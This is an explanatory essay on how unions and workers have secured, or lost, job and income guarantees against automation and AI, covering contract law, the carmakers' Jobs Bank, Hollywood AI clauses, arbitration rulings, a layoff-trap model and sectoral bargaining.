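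Suppose an employer offers a union one of three guarantees. The first puts $100 million in trust now. The second is a levy of $1 a ton for 20 years on cargo that starts at 10 million tons a year and grows by 5 percent annually. The third guarantees wages that cost $10 million in the first year and 5 percent less each later year, as attrition shrinks the workforce. Ignoring interest, the levy raises 10 × (1.05²⁰ − 1) / 0.05, or $331 million. The wages over 20 years come to 10 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) / 0.05, or $128 million. The last column of the table assumes that the levy and the wage guarantee both end with a five-year contract.

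| Guarantee | Paid over 20 years | Paid if the employer fails after 10 years | Paid if the contract ends after 5 years and nobody renews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Levy | $331 million | $126 million | $55 million |
| Wages | $128 million | $80 million | $45 million |

The levy is by far the best offer if trade grows and the employer survives. It overtakes the trust in the ninth year, while the wages take until the fourteenth. A union that cares only about the average outcome should prefer the trust to the wages if the employer has more than about a 1 in 30 chance of failing each year. It should prefer the trust to the levy only if that chance is above about 1 in 8. But much of the levy's advantage comes from the growth in cargo. If tonnage shrank by 5 percent a year instead, the levy would raise $128 million, the same as the wages.

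At 5 percent annual interest, the full 20 years of the levy are worth $200 million today and the wages only $91 million, so the trust is worth more than the wages even if the employer survives. Interest also makes a partial trust fairly cheap. An employer that paid the first ten years of wages out of revenue could secure the second ten by putting about $24 million in trust at the start. Workers would still lose if the employer failed early, but they would have some protection in the later years, when they had the least leverage.

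### Does the promise end with the contract?

In the example, the wage guarantee is worth $83 million more if it survives the end of a five-year contract. In the United States, whether it survives can depend on a few words in the contract.

According to Justia's *M&G Polymers USA, LLC v. Tackett* (2015), a summary of the leading case, M&G bought a polyester plant in 2000 and promised certain retirees "a full Company contribution" toward their health care. The promise ran for the duration of an agreement the parties could renegotiate after three years. When the agreement expired, the company told the retirees to pay part of the cost. About 500 of them sued, according to OnLabor's *Determining Whether Retiree Benefits Vest for Life*.

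The retirees won in the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Since a 1983 case called *Yard-Man*, the Sixth Circuit had generally presumed that unions and employers meant retirees' health benefits to last for life. In 2015 the Supreme Court rejected that presumption, which it described as "placing a thumb on the scale" for retirees. *Justices reject presumption of health-benefit vesting* (Mann 2015) explains that the Supreme Court told the lower court to read the contract like any other. It did not decide whether these retirees were entitled to free health care. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes that a union and an employer can still agree on lifetime benefits. But if the contract does not mention how long the benefits last, a court may not infer that they last for life.

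The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *CNH Industrial N. V. v. Reese* (2018). A 1998 contract at the manufacturer CNH gave health care to people who retired under its pension plan, while other coverage, such as life insurance, stopped at retirement. The Sixth Circuit thought these terms made the contract ambiguous, so it looked at outside evidence and again found for the retirees. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing argument, after the retirees had been in court for 14 years. The Court held that the health care ended with the contract in May 2004, because the contract had a general end date and no separate one for health care. If the parties had wanted lifetime benefits, the Court wrote, "they easily could have said so in the text."

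There is a reasonable case for the old presumption. The Sixth Circuit treated health care as delayed pay for work already done. Retirees also cannot strike when the next contract comes up, so a benefit that ends with the contract leaves them dependent on people who are still working. But an employer that signs a contract with an end date has some right to rely on that date. A union can ask for a lifetime promise, although it will probably have to give up something else to get it.

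Both cases concerned retirees' health care, but the Court relied on ordinary contract law, so it would probably treat a job guarantee the same way. By this standard, the New York printers' 1974 guarantee looks strong. It held even if the two sides never signed another contract, according to *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker 2022), a study of how unions respond to automation. The Pacific Coast ban on layoffs looks weak because it lapses with each contract.

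Pensions have more protection. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) does not require employers to offer them, but employers that do must meet federal standards on when the right to a pension vests and how much money to set aside each year, as the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA)* explains. If a plan fails, a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, pays part of the pensions. ERISA exempts health plans from the vesting and funding rules.

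A promise of future wages is usually not backed by a fund either. In *Collective Bargaining Agreements and the Bankruptcy Code*, the bankruptcy lawyers Updike and Bagby conclude from rulings on Northwest Airlines that workers may not even have a claim for damages if a bankruptcy court lets the employer reject the contract under Section 1113.

### What happened to the carmakers' promises

By the time the financial crisis reached them in 2008, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler had made both funded and unfunded promises to workers. The unfunded promise closest to the printers' guarantee was the Jobs Bank. In 1984 the United Auto Workers (UAW) agreed to let the three companies automate their factories in exchange for the Jobs Bank, according to the trade magazine Assembly's *Breaking the Bank*. Workers who lost their positions stayed on the payroll until the company found them other jobs. In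 the meantime they could study, do community service or, in some cases, sit around the factory. The Detroit Bureau, a news site about the car industry, puts their pay at up to 85 percent of normal pay, while Workforce's *UAW Agrees to Drop Jobs Bank at General Motors* (2009) puts it at nearly 100 percent.

The carmakers expected growth to bring most of these people back to the assembly lines. Instead, GM's US workforce fell from 191,000 in 2000 to 96,500 in 2008, according to *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry*, a report to Congress by Canis, Bickley and colleagues (2009). Unlike a guarantee for a closed list of people, the Jobs Bank cost more whenever falling sales reduced the companies' need for workers, which was also when they could least afford it.

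In December 2008, while the carmakers were asking Congress for loans, UAW members voted to suspend the Jobs Bank, according to PBS (2009). The government then required GM and Chrysler to close it as a condition of $17.4 billion in loans. Chrysler closed its bank in January, and the last 1,600 people in GM's bank left on February 2. They moved to state unemployment benefits and company supplements worth about 72 percent of normal pay. Ford, which had declined the loans, got the same concession from the union.

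Cost alone doesn't explain the closure well. The 1,600 people in GM's Jobs Bank equaled less than 3 percent of its 62,000 hourly production workers. Even at $150,000 each per year, which is probably too high, they would have cost $240 million, while GM lost $30.9 billion in 2008. The Detroit Bureau reports that lawmakers saw the Jobs Bank as a symbol of waste, much like the corporate jets that the companies' chief executives had taken to Washington. The case resembles the *Daily News* bankruptcy, in which a guarantee survived until the employer needed money from someone who had never agreed to the guarantee. The Jobs Bank had by then lasted about 24 years, longer than the printers' guarantee at the *News*.

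The carmakers had partly funded the health care they had promised retirees. In 2007 they agreed to transfer this obligation to independent trusts from 2010, with enough money to cover about 64 percent of the expected cost. GM did not pay all it owed in 2008, and the UAW agreed to postpone payments. The Treasury's loan terms then set a target for GM and Chrysler to replace half of the promised cash with company shares. The companies could renegotiate what they still owed the trusts, but not the money they had already handed over.

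The pensions had separate funds and federal insurance, and the carmakers were still running the plans in May 2009. But the pensions were less secure than they had seemed. GM's US pension funds had an $18.8 billion surplus at the end of 2007, but a year later GM reported a $12.4 billion pension deficit. Investment losses explain much of the change, but Canis and colleagues cite a newspaper's analysis that GM also took $8.7 billion out of the pension fund to pay for buyouts and the health trust. This was legal because the fund had appeared to have a surplus.

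In January 2009 the federal insurer estimated that the three companies' pension plans would be $41 billion short if they all ended. It would have covered only $13 billion, leaving workers and retirees to lose the other $28 billion. One reason is the ceiling on insured pensions, which was $54,000 a year for someone retiring at 65 from a plan that ended in 2009. The insurer also had a deficit. Even so, a pensioner could expect to keep most or all of a modest pension if the employer failed, while someone in the Jobs Bank had no fund or insurer to turn to.

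### Laws, shares and board votes

A statute can bind every employer in an industry indefinitely, and officials and courts enforce it. But legislators can repeal it, as Parliament did with the British dock scheme in 1989. How much workers lose depends on what the statute gave them. British dockers had a right to stay employed, and that right ended with the law. If Congress repealed ERISA's funding rules, employers could stop paying into pension funds, but the money already there would presumably still belong to the plans. A law that makes employers set money aside can therefore give workers some protection even after its repeal.

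Workers who own part of a company share in the profits from its machines, even if the company no longer needs their labor. Company law protects their claim, because directors normally cannot pay other shareholders a dividend without also paying workers who hold the same kind of shares. But directors can pay no dividend at all, or issue new shares that reduce the workers' portion. Shares also lose their value if the employer fails. If the union in the example had taken its $100 million in shares and the employer had failed after ten years, the union would have received only the dividends paid by then. A public wealth fund that owns shares in many companies carries less of this risk.

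The UAW's health trust bore the risk at Chrysler, which owed $10.6 billion for retirees' health care when it ran out of money. Under the bankruptcy plan of April 2009, the trust would own most of the new company. Canis and colleagues give the trust's stake as 68 percent in one place and 55 percent in others. Both figures make sense if the stake started at 68 percent and fell to 55 percent as the Italian carmaker Fiat raised its own from 20 to 35 percent.

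Critics objected that the trust was getting shares while lenders with a stronger legal claim would not be repaid in full. A law professor replied that the new owner was paying the trust, not the bankrupt company, so the payment broke no rule about who gets paid first. The Obama administration supported the plan and was helping to finance the rescue. A union without such an ally might have received much less for an unpaid debt.

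Half the votes on a board can give workers a veto instead of a share of the profits, as on Britain's local dock boards. With only a few seats on a company's board, workers can argue against a decision but can't block it. Even a veto helps only with decisions the board controls, and the dock boards could not stop shipping companies from using other ports.

### Control of the new work

Workers can also protect themselves by ensuring that the employer will need them again. Pacific Coast dockworkers did this by securing the right to maintenance work, and Atlantic dockworkers by securing the right to operate ship-to-shore cranes. An arbitrator can enforce that right while the contract lasts. After that, the union has to rely on the harm it could do by withholding the work, so the protection fails once the employer can hire others to do the work or manage without it.

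New York's newspaper printers lost control of new equipment in this way. According to Parker, their union, Local 6, tried from 1948 to gain jurisdiction over each new typesetting process before the newspapers could use it. By the time it succeeded in 1955, other American newspapers had about 3,000 tape-driven teletypesetters, while New York's daily papers had none in their composing rooms.

The union then used its jurisdiction to make the machines expensive. Under a 1961 agreement, a newspaper that wanted teletypesetters had to train twice as many operators as it needed. The training lasted 70 weeks at full pay and cost another $2,000 per person. Printers also had to watch the automatic casting machines, with no more than three machines to a printer. By 1962 only newspapers that printed editions outside New York had found the equipment worth having.

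In 1965 the printers won a veto over any new automated equipment. They defended it by holding union meetings during working hours, which by late April 1967 took up 15 hours of every workday at the *Daily News*. The *Long Island Star-Journal* argued that it would have to close unless it could automate. The union refused to allow it and struck the paper in March 1968, and the paper closed for good.

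The veto stopped working when the *News* brought in photocomposition machines and had people outside the union run them. In 1974, after 19 days of slowdowns, the paper began using the machines for its regular editions, and the strike that followed lasted only 16 days. Besides the lifetime jobs, the union won better pensions and early retirement bonuses of up to $15,000. The printers might have got more by selling the veto in the late 1960s, when no paper could automate without their consent. But some publishers were short of money by then, and few printers would have wanted to sell while the veto was working.

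The printers' rules made it expensive to run the machines with union labor, which gave publishers a reason to find other operators. Maintenance work on the Pacific Coast may be a safer source of leverage because a terminal can save money by automating and still employ the union's mechanics. But manufacturers could weaken the union's position by designing equipment that needs fewer repairs or that their own technicians can fix remotely.

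### Why some unions can bargain again

A union's chances of bargaining again depend partly on the range of jobs its members do. Parker argues that a union whose members all do the same job will fight a machine that can replace them, because automation harms its members while any benefits go to people in other unions. A union with members in many occupations is more likely to accept the machine, because most of them will keep their jobs. They may also get cleaner work or higher pay if the company becomes more profitable.

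Parker tests this by comparing Local 6 with the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, and its industrial unions, which organize everyone in an industry regardless of occupation. He examined the AFL-CIO's archives for 1954 to 1969. The federation's president declared in 1956 that "labor welcomes these technological changes," and its unions did not seek a ban on machines. They asked for retraining, severance pay, early retirement and for any job cuts to come through attrition. But Local 6 fought automation with strikes and slowdowns.

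The printers' votes are the most persuasive part of the study. Members approved the 1965 contract, which gave them the veto, by 442 to 28. They were much less willing to approve contracts that allowed even limited automation. In 1961 they rejected one such contract before approving it by only 3,798 to 3,548, and in 1963 they again voted no before voting yes. The exception was the 1974 contract, which won 96 percent of the vote. Its job guarantee probably explains much of this support, although the printers had also just learned that the *News* could publish without them.

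The rest of the comparison is less convincing. A federation's pamphlets and testimony to Congress are different evidence from a local union's strikes, since the federation did not have to decide whether a particular machine could enter a particular plant. Industrial unions also tend to be larger and represent less skilled workers, which could account for some of the difference. Parker acknowledges that problem and acknowledges that he found no direct evidence of members pressuring the federation's leaders.

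The theory is about how a union first reacts to automation, but it also has implications for later negotiations. When machines replace one occupation in a broad union, the other members can still strike, but they may not want to strike for a guarantee that doesn't cover them. This may have decided the 2009 vote at the *Boston Globe*. In a narrow union like Local 6, the members agree, but their number keeps falling. A dockworkers' union that adds mechanics to its crane operators and clerks may get some of the benefits of both kinds of union if all its members work under the same contract and have the same guarantee.

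Rotterdam's dockworkers had a narrow union, in Parker's classification, but still got a settlement. On January 7, 2016, they stopped work for 24 hours over plans to automate terminals in the port. The port had handled more than 13 percent of the containers passing through European Union ports the year before. Several more strikes followed, and in July the dockworkers let the automation go ahead in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. A union's opposition to machines may therefore be the first stage of negotiating the terms for accepting them, which makes Parker's distinction between resisting and accepting less clear than it looks.

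The Rotterdam guarantee lasted only about four years, so the dockworkers would soon have to bargain for another. This is less risky in ports than in most industries, because a terminal has to be on deep water with roads and railways behind it, and its owner cannot easily move the cranes to a place without a union. Rupert Murdoch, by contrast, could move his London newspapers to a new plant at Wapping. But shipping companies can still take their cargo to another port. Rotterdam itself had gained business from companies that left London to escape strikes.

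The Pacific Coast record suggests that growth in trade also helps a guarantee last. When cargo increases, employers have more to lose from a strike and more money for a settlement, and they may still need most of their workforce after they automate. The UAW, by contrast, had to defend the Jobs Bank while the carmakers were closing factories, and New York's printers worked in an industry that was losing newspapers.

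A guarantee can also last longer if competing employers are bound by the same terms. US dockworkers bargain with employers' associations, so if one terminal closes, the guarantee survives at the others, and no member can gain an advantage by dropping it alone. The UAW had similar terms at GM, Ford and Chrysler but not at the foreign-owned car factories in the United States. The Detroit Bureau reported that those factories were also not hiring former Detroit workers.

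Parker's study does not test the effects of location, trade growth or industry-wide bargaining. These effects are also hard to separate from the history of the docks, because the Pacific Coast has had all three for most of the time since 1960. The British case suggests that a fixed location and growing trade are not enough if the growth takes place in ports the guarantee does not cover.

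## What have unions secured against AI so far?

Most of the AI terms that unions have won since 2023 require employers to notify workers, consult them or get their consent. A few make it harder or more expensive to replace people. None of the terms described below is backed by money an employer has set aside for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most of the contracts last two to five years, so unions will have to win these terms again as AI improves.

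### Notice and consultation

Hollywood's screenwriters won their first AI terms in September 2023, after a 148-day strike, according to Coyle (2023). The studios agreed to meet the Writers Guild of America (WGA) at least twice a year, at the union's request, to discuss their current and planned uses of generative AI. The Authors Guild, a separate organization, noted that these meetings would be confidential and that both sides had reserved their rights on whatever the new terms left open.

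The next contract requires a studio to notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train AI. Under the memorandum of agreement published by WGA (2026), this applies only if the studio receives payment, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the system is commercially available to the public. A studio could therefore train a private system on its own scripts, or license them to a sister company, without notifying the guild under this clause. If the guild asks, the studio must discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any", but the contract does not promise any payment. WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a guide for members, makes this sound stronger by saying that companies must give notice "including any remuneration for writers".

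Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, went further on consultation in a 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents 62,000 nurses, technicians and other workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, workers have a say at every stage, from identifying problems to designing tools and training staff. A small task force of senior people sets the strategy, while thousands of teams in wards and clinics look for problems that AI could solve.

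Kaiser also stands to gain, since researchers found that front-line workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. An employer that needs its workers' knowledge and goodwill has a reason to keep consulting them, at least until the tools work well. But workers who help design a tool may also show the employer how to manage with fewer of them.

The Communications Workers of America has sought privacy protections and training before employers introduce AI. It won part of this from Microsoft in 2025.

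### Consent and credit

The writers' 2023 contract also established that AI is not a writer. Otherwise, a studio might generate a screenplay with AI, hand it to a writer and pay only for a rewrite, which costs less than an original script. Under the contract, the studio must treat that person as the first writer. It must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives writers, and cannot require them to use AI. These rules protect a writer's fee once a studio has decided to hire one.

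In 2025, actors in commercials won a requirement that advertisers get a performer's permission before creating a digital replica of them or training AI on their data. According to their union, SAG-AFTRA, an advertiser that uses the replica to generate a performance must pay one and a half times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and using the commercial. The advertiser may still save on studio time and travel.

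This is the nearest equivalent to the container royalty that Atlantic dockworkers won in 1960, since the employer pays each time it uses the new technology. But the port's dockworkers shared the royalty, whereas the replica fee goes to the person whose likeness the advertiser copied. Consent also protects unknown actors less than famous ones, because an unknown actor who refuses may lose the job to someone who agrees.

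Writers have largely left it to the courts to decide whether AI companies may train on their work. In 2023 their guild reserved the right to argue that such training is illegal, and in October 2026 it joined briefs supporting *The New York Times* against Microsoft and OpenAI. A victory for the newspaper would help copyright owners, but studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers might then have to bargain with the studios for a share of the license fees.

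### Limits on replacement

The actors' 2026 film and television contract limits the use of "synthetic performers", characters that AI generates without copying any particular person. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios agreed to keep using union performers "overwhelmingly". If they give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play, it must bring "significant additional value" to the production. The union's own description, in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, contains a weaker commitment, a statement of what the producers do not intend to do.

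A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain. If they fail to agree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. If damages were capped at the actor's fee, a producer who broke the rule would pay no more than one who hired an actor.

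The test of additional value is the limit's weak point. As synthetic performers improve, more of them could pass it, so the limit may loosen just as actors come to need it. How well the limit protects actors will also depend largely on whether an arbitrator counts a smaller budget as additional value.

Journalists have sought similar limits from newspapers. The *Seattle Times* has agreed that AI will not write stories or interview sources. But Kaste (2026) reports in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* that union members picketed in September because copy editors, photographers and others had no such protection. In October, *Philadelphia Inquirer* staff approved a three-year contract limiting the paper's use of AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*.

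A ban on AI writing stories may also leave a large gap for tools that rewrite them. The newspaper company McClatchy has a tool, powered by Anthropic's Claude, that rewrites its reporters' articles for different lengths and audiences. Phillips, in *AI, meet CBA*, quotes an account of a reporter at the *Tacoma News Tribune* who found a colleague's feature republished in a flatter style and without the byline. Because a person reported and wrote the original, a publisher could argue that such a tool only edits, and the Seattle union says editing work is unprotected.

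Staffing rules may protect jobs better, even when they don't mention AI. The writers' contract already required some television productions to employ two writers besides the showrunner. From 2027 the requirement will cover more pay-television and streaming series, according to the WGA's summary. An arbitrator can check whether a production has two writers more easily than measure additional value. The Atlantic dockworkers have a similar rule, a minimum of one operator per new crane, as well as a ban on full automation.

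### Severance and other money

The Culinary Union's five-year contracts, negotiated in 2023, give Las Vegas hotel workers who lose their jobs to technology extra severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service, plus benefits. They also require employers to bargain over introducing AI. Severance makes automation more expensive and gives workers some cash, but employers pay it only when they lay someone off. A casino company in bankruptcy might not pay it in full, and a layoff after the contract ends might not qualify.

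The writers won a large sum in 2026, but it was for health care. The guild expects at least $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund over four years, $280 million of it new money from the companies. The previous increase, in 2017, was worth a projected $66 million over three years. The fund needed the money because medical costs had risen and the industry had shrunk, leaving more writers relying on coverage between jobs.

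That coverage is the closest thing writers have to a fund for people without work, and the same contract made it less generous. Writers earn points in good years and use them to stay insured in bad ones. Ten points used to provide a year of coverage, but from January 2027 they will provide seven and a half months in the main plan, or a year in a cheaper plan with fewer doctors. A writer will also have to earn $200,000 in a year to gain any points, whereas anyone who qualified for coverage used to gain one.

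The table sets out the agreements whose length is known, along with the Ontario hospital agreement discussed below.

| Agreement | Main protection | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters, 2026 | Notice of some AI licenses, talks, rules on credit and pay | May 1, 2030 |
| Film and television actors, 2026 | Limit on synthetic performers | June 30, 2030 |
| Las Vegas hotel workers, 2023 | Severance, bargaining over AI | 2028 |
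| *Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2026 | Limits on the paper's use of AI | After three years |
| Ontario hospitals, 2025 | General clause on technological change | March 31, 2027 |

No union in the table has a general claim on what employers save by using AI, or a fund for displaced workers like the one Pacific Coast dockworkers obtained in 1960.

### When the contracts end

Arbitrators are the main enforcers of these clauses, but their authority can end with the contract. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA told its members that the arbitration terms of their previous contract no longer applied after it terminated, so the union could not arbitrate later claims unless the producer had separately agreed to arbitration. US employers must generally keep most other terms in place while bargaining over a new contract, but they can impose their final offer once talks reach a deadlock.

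The actors' previous agreement was set to expire on June 30, 2026, but to continue after that until either side gave 60 days' notice, according to SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*. Such a clause prevents an accidental gap between contracts, but it doesn't stop an employer from ending the agreement.

The Hollywood actors' and screenwriters' unions both accepted four-year contracts in 2026 instead of the usual three-year ones. The actors' agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). If AI is eroding the unions' leverage, a longer contract gives them an extra year of terms they might not win again. But the screenwriters mostly have rights to notice and discussion. If studios start using AI in ways that neither side foresaw, writers may not be able to strike over it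 until 2030.

### Rulings so far

Arbitrators have begun to rule on AI. In late 2025, one found that the news organization *Politico* had broken its contract with the NewsGuild, which represents journalists and other media workers, by introducing AI tools without the required human oversight or 60 days' notice. The ruling shows that an arbitrator will enforce a precise clause on notice and editorial standards, but it did not test whether such a clause can save jobs.

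In September 2026, an arbitrator ruled that Oxford University Press had violated its NewsGuild contract when it laid off 13 people in 2024, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*. The contract limited sending work abroad or giving it to people outside the union. The arbitrator told the two sides to negotiate a remedy and promised to set one by November if they failed. The case was not about AI, but unions could try to use similar clauses against it. They would first have to persuade an arbitrator that software counts as someone outside the union. The workers also waited about two years for the ruling, and the employer could organize the work without them in the meantime.

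The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked arbitrators for a new clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. A three-member board refused on August 17, 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Hospital workers in Ontario cannot lawfully strike, so arbitrators settle the terms of their contracts when talks fail. The award covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals.

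The board reasoned that the existing article on technological change was broad enough to cover AI. The union lost, but it can now cite the board if a hospital claims that the article does not apply. However, the union had wanted notice of any expected use of AI, and a general article may require less. The case also suggests that arbitrators who write contracts will be cautious about adding protections that the employer has not accepted. Workers who cannot strike may therefore find it hard to get a strong AI clause through arbitration.

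In its 2025 bargaining guide, the Canadian Union of Public Employees argues that no single AI clause can protect workers and recommends that local unions review the whole contract. It suggests, for example, using bans on contracting out to stop employers from giving members' work to AI.

### Must a US employer bargain before replacing workers with AI?

A union without an AI clause has to rely on federal labor law, and the National Labor Relations Board has not yet ruled on layoffs caused by AI. The union can still bargain over the effects of a layoff, but by then the employer has already decided to make it. Whether the employer must bargain over the decision itself depends largely on its motive for the layoff.

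In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a paper manufacturer should have bargained before it gave its maintenance work to a contractor, because the company was still running the same business and wanted cheaper labor. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Court let an employer close part of its business without bargaining over the closure, because the employer's decision depended on whether that part was profitable.

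An insurer that replaces claims clerks with software doing the same work looks like the employer in *Fibreboard*. A manufacturer that uses AI to invent new products is closer to the one in *First National*. Many employers will do both at once, as when a newspaper lays off copy editors while launching newsletters written by AI. In the one automation case since 1981, a federal appeals court sided with film projectionists because their employer had laid them off years after installing the new equipment, which suggested that it only wanted to save on wages. A well-advised employer might now announce layoffs and a new business strategy together, so that the layoffs appear to be part of the strategy.

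A contract can change an employer's duty to bargain. Employers often negotiate clauses that reserve certain decisions to management, and the National Labor Relations Board has changed its position several times on how specific such a clause must be. Unions have negotiated clauses against subcontracting, which may also cover AI.

In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, arguing that the company should have bargained before replacing performers' work with AI. A ruling could take years because the Board has a severe backlog. Unions have also withdrawn some novel cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees would set a bad precedent. Even a favorable ruling would only require the employer to bargain in good faith, and as Estlund noted, it could still automate once the talks reached a deadlock.

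### How much leverage do workers have now?

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, argues that workers still have significant leverage over AI, and some clearly do. The Hollywood strikes of 2023 stopped production, and studios that want to copy an actor need the actor's consent. Kaiser wants its staff to find uses for AI and accept the results, and it would struggle to force them to do either well.

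But most workers have no union to organize this leverage. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The case for tripling union membership*, more than a third of US private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, compared with about 6 percent today. An employer can usually replace a worker who refuses to cooperate alone.

AI is also already doing work that used to require people. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI. Executives may exaggerate AI's part in such cuts, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales or past overhiring. After a round of layoffs at McClatchy, a reporter told the Columbia Journalism Review that AI is "clearly part of the plan moving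 forward" (*McClatchy's post-layoff future*).

The TUC's argument is therefore most convincing for workers who can still stop production, or who own something the employer needs, such as their likeness. It is weakest for people in customer support and routine office work, few of whom have a union. The screenwriters are in between. They gained much more on AI in 2023, after a long strike, than in 2026, when they settled four weeks before their contract expired. Their leverage may have fallen as the industry shrank, or they may have preferred to use it for the health fund. Both may be true, because a union with more leverage might not have had to choose between the health fund and AI terms.

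### The AI Layoff Trap

A strong union at one company may be unable to address the harm that layoffs do elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. When a company lays people off, it keeps all the wage savings. But the laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales are its competitors'.

In one of their numerical examples, seven identical firms pay workers 100 for each task, which AI can do for 30, a saving of 70. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits, and so loses 70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by 35. The firm that automated the task loses only a seventh of that, or 5, and the other six firms lose the remaining 30.

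Some tasks are harder to hand to AI than others, so the cost of integrating it rises with each further task, from nothing for the first to 100 for the last. A firm deciding alone automates until that cost reaches 65, which is the 70 it saves on a task minus the 5 it loses in its own sales, so it automates 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count their combined lost sales of 35 and stop at 35 percent. Profits per task would then be about 6 higher than with no automation, instead of less than 2 higher. Owners and workers would both be better off with less automation, but no firm gains by automating less on its own.

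Suppose a union at one firm wins severance for each automated task. The firm automates less, and the displaced workers have more to spend. But the remaining harm falls on the owners of other firms, who are not in the negotiations. Workers who keep their jobs at those firms lose nothing in the model, so they have no reason to join. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that severance narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly, but closes it only if it replaces all the lost income. In this example, severance would have to be 70 per task, which is the whole saving, so no firm would automate anything.

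But the example allows a more hopeful reading. The table shows the share of tasks that firms would automate under different arrangements, calculated with the model's formulas.

| Arrangement | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| Each firm decides alone | 65% |
| Every firm pays severance of 20 per task | 46% |
| Every firm pays severance of about 32 per task | 35% |
| One firm pays 32 and the other six pay nothing | 35% at that firm, 65% at the others |
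| Four firms decide together | 50% at those four, 65% at the others |
| All seven firms decide together | 35% |

Severance of 32 at every firm would bring automation down to 35 percent, the rate the owners would have chosen together without severance. The paper still counts a gap because severance makes automation less profitable, so the owners would now prefer an even lower rate. A union at one firm, however, has no reason to aim for 35 percent and cannot impose it on the other six firms.

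The paper's result comes from a theoretical model and depends heavily on its assumptions. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is also unrealistic. Screenwriters, for example, are a tiny part of the film audience, so laying them off would barely affect ticket sales. The argument is more plausible when AI replaces people in many industries at once, but then even an agreement covering one whole industry would miss most of the harm.

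### Bargaining for a whole industry

Sectoral bargaining sets terms for every employer in an industry, including those whose workers have no union. Two American research groups proposed it for AI in late 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough to protect people during technological change. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also supports industry standard boards, which are public bodies that can set minimum terms for an industry.

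The Layoff Trap offers some support for sectoral agreements, although it favors a tax on automation. It argues that a voluntary agreement between firms would probably fail, because each firm would gain by cheating and none could see how far its rivals had automated. A sectoral agreement with the force of law would make cheating riskier, and union members inside each firm could report it. The agreement would also keep firms that pay severance from losing business to firms that don't.

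Coverage would still be a problem. Britain's dock scheme bound every employer in the listed ports, and trade grew in the ports it left out. Hollywood's contracts already cover a long list of companies, but a new studio that made films largely with AI could decline to sign. A law could bind that studio if it operated in the United States, but not if it worked from abroad.

Employers have reasonable objections to sectoral bargaining. A rule that suits a hospital chain with its own software engineers may be too expensive for a rural clinic. Large companies could also use common standards to burden smaller competitors. Firms whose workers never voted for a union would have to accept terms they had little part in negotiating, and a board that met every few years might regulate tools that were already obsolete. Some of these problems have partial solutions, such as exemptions for small firms, but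 each exemption would let companies move work to the exempt firms.

Employers may fight hard, as they did in California. In 2022 the state passed a law creating a council to set pay and conditions in fast-food restaurants. The industry gathered enough signatures to suspend the law until a referendum, and the next year the state replaced it with a higher minimum wage and a council with narrower powers.

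Other proposals would strengthen ordinary bargaining first. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, supports the PRO Act, which would bar employers from permanently replacing strikers and make it easier to form unions. In December, In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged the labor movement to press the incoming Democratic Congress to pass the bill, though President Trump could veto it. The bill would restore some of the leverage that US workers lost to the 1938 ruling on permanent replacements. But it restricts replacing strikers with other people, so an employer could still operate through a strike if AI could do the strikers' work.

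## Can citizens secure guarantees before AI replaces most work?

People without a union still have some leverage. Governments need them to pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need them as workers and customers. If AI replaced most work, whole populations could end up like New York's printers after 1974, relying on promises they could no longer enforce by stopping work. They would still have votes, and some would have property, but both are worth little unless the government respects them.

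### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human work. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labor. Consumer spending, which comes largely from wages, is about 70 percent of GDP.

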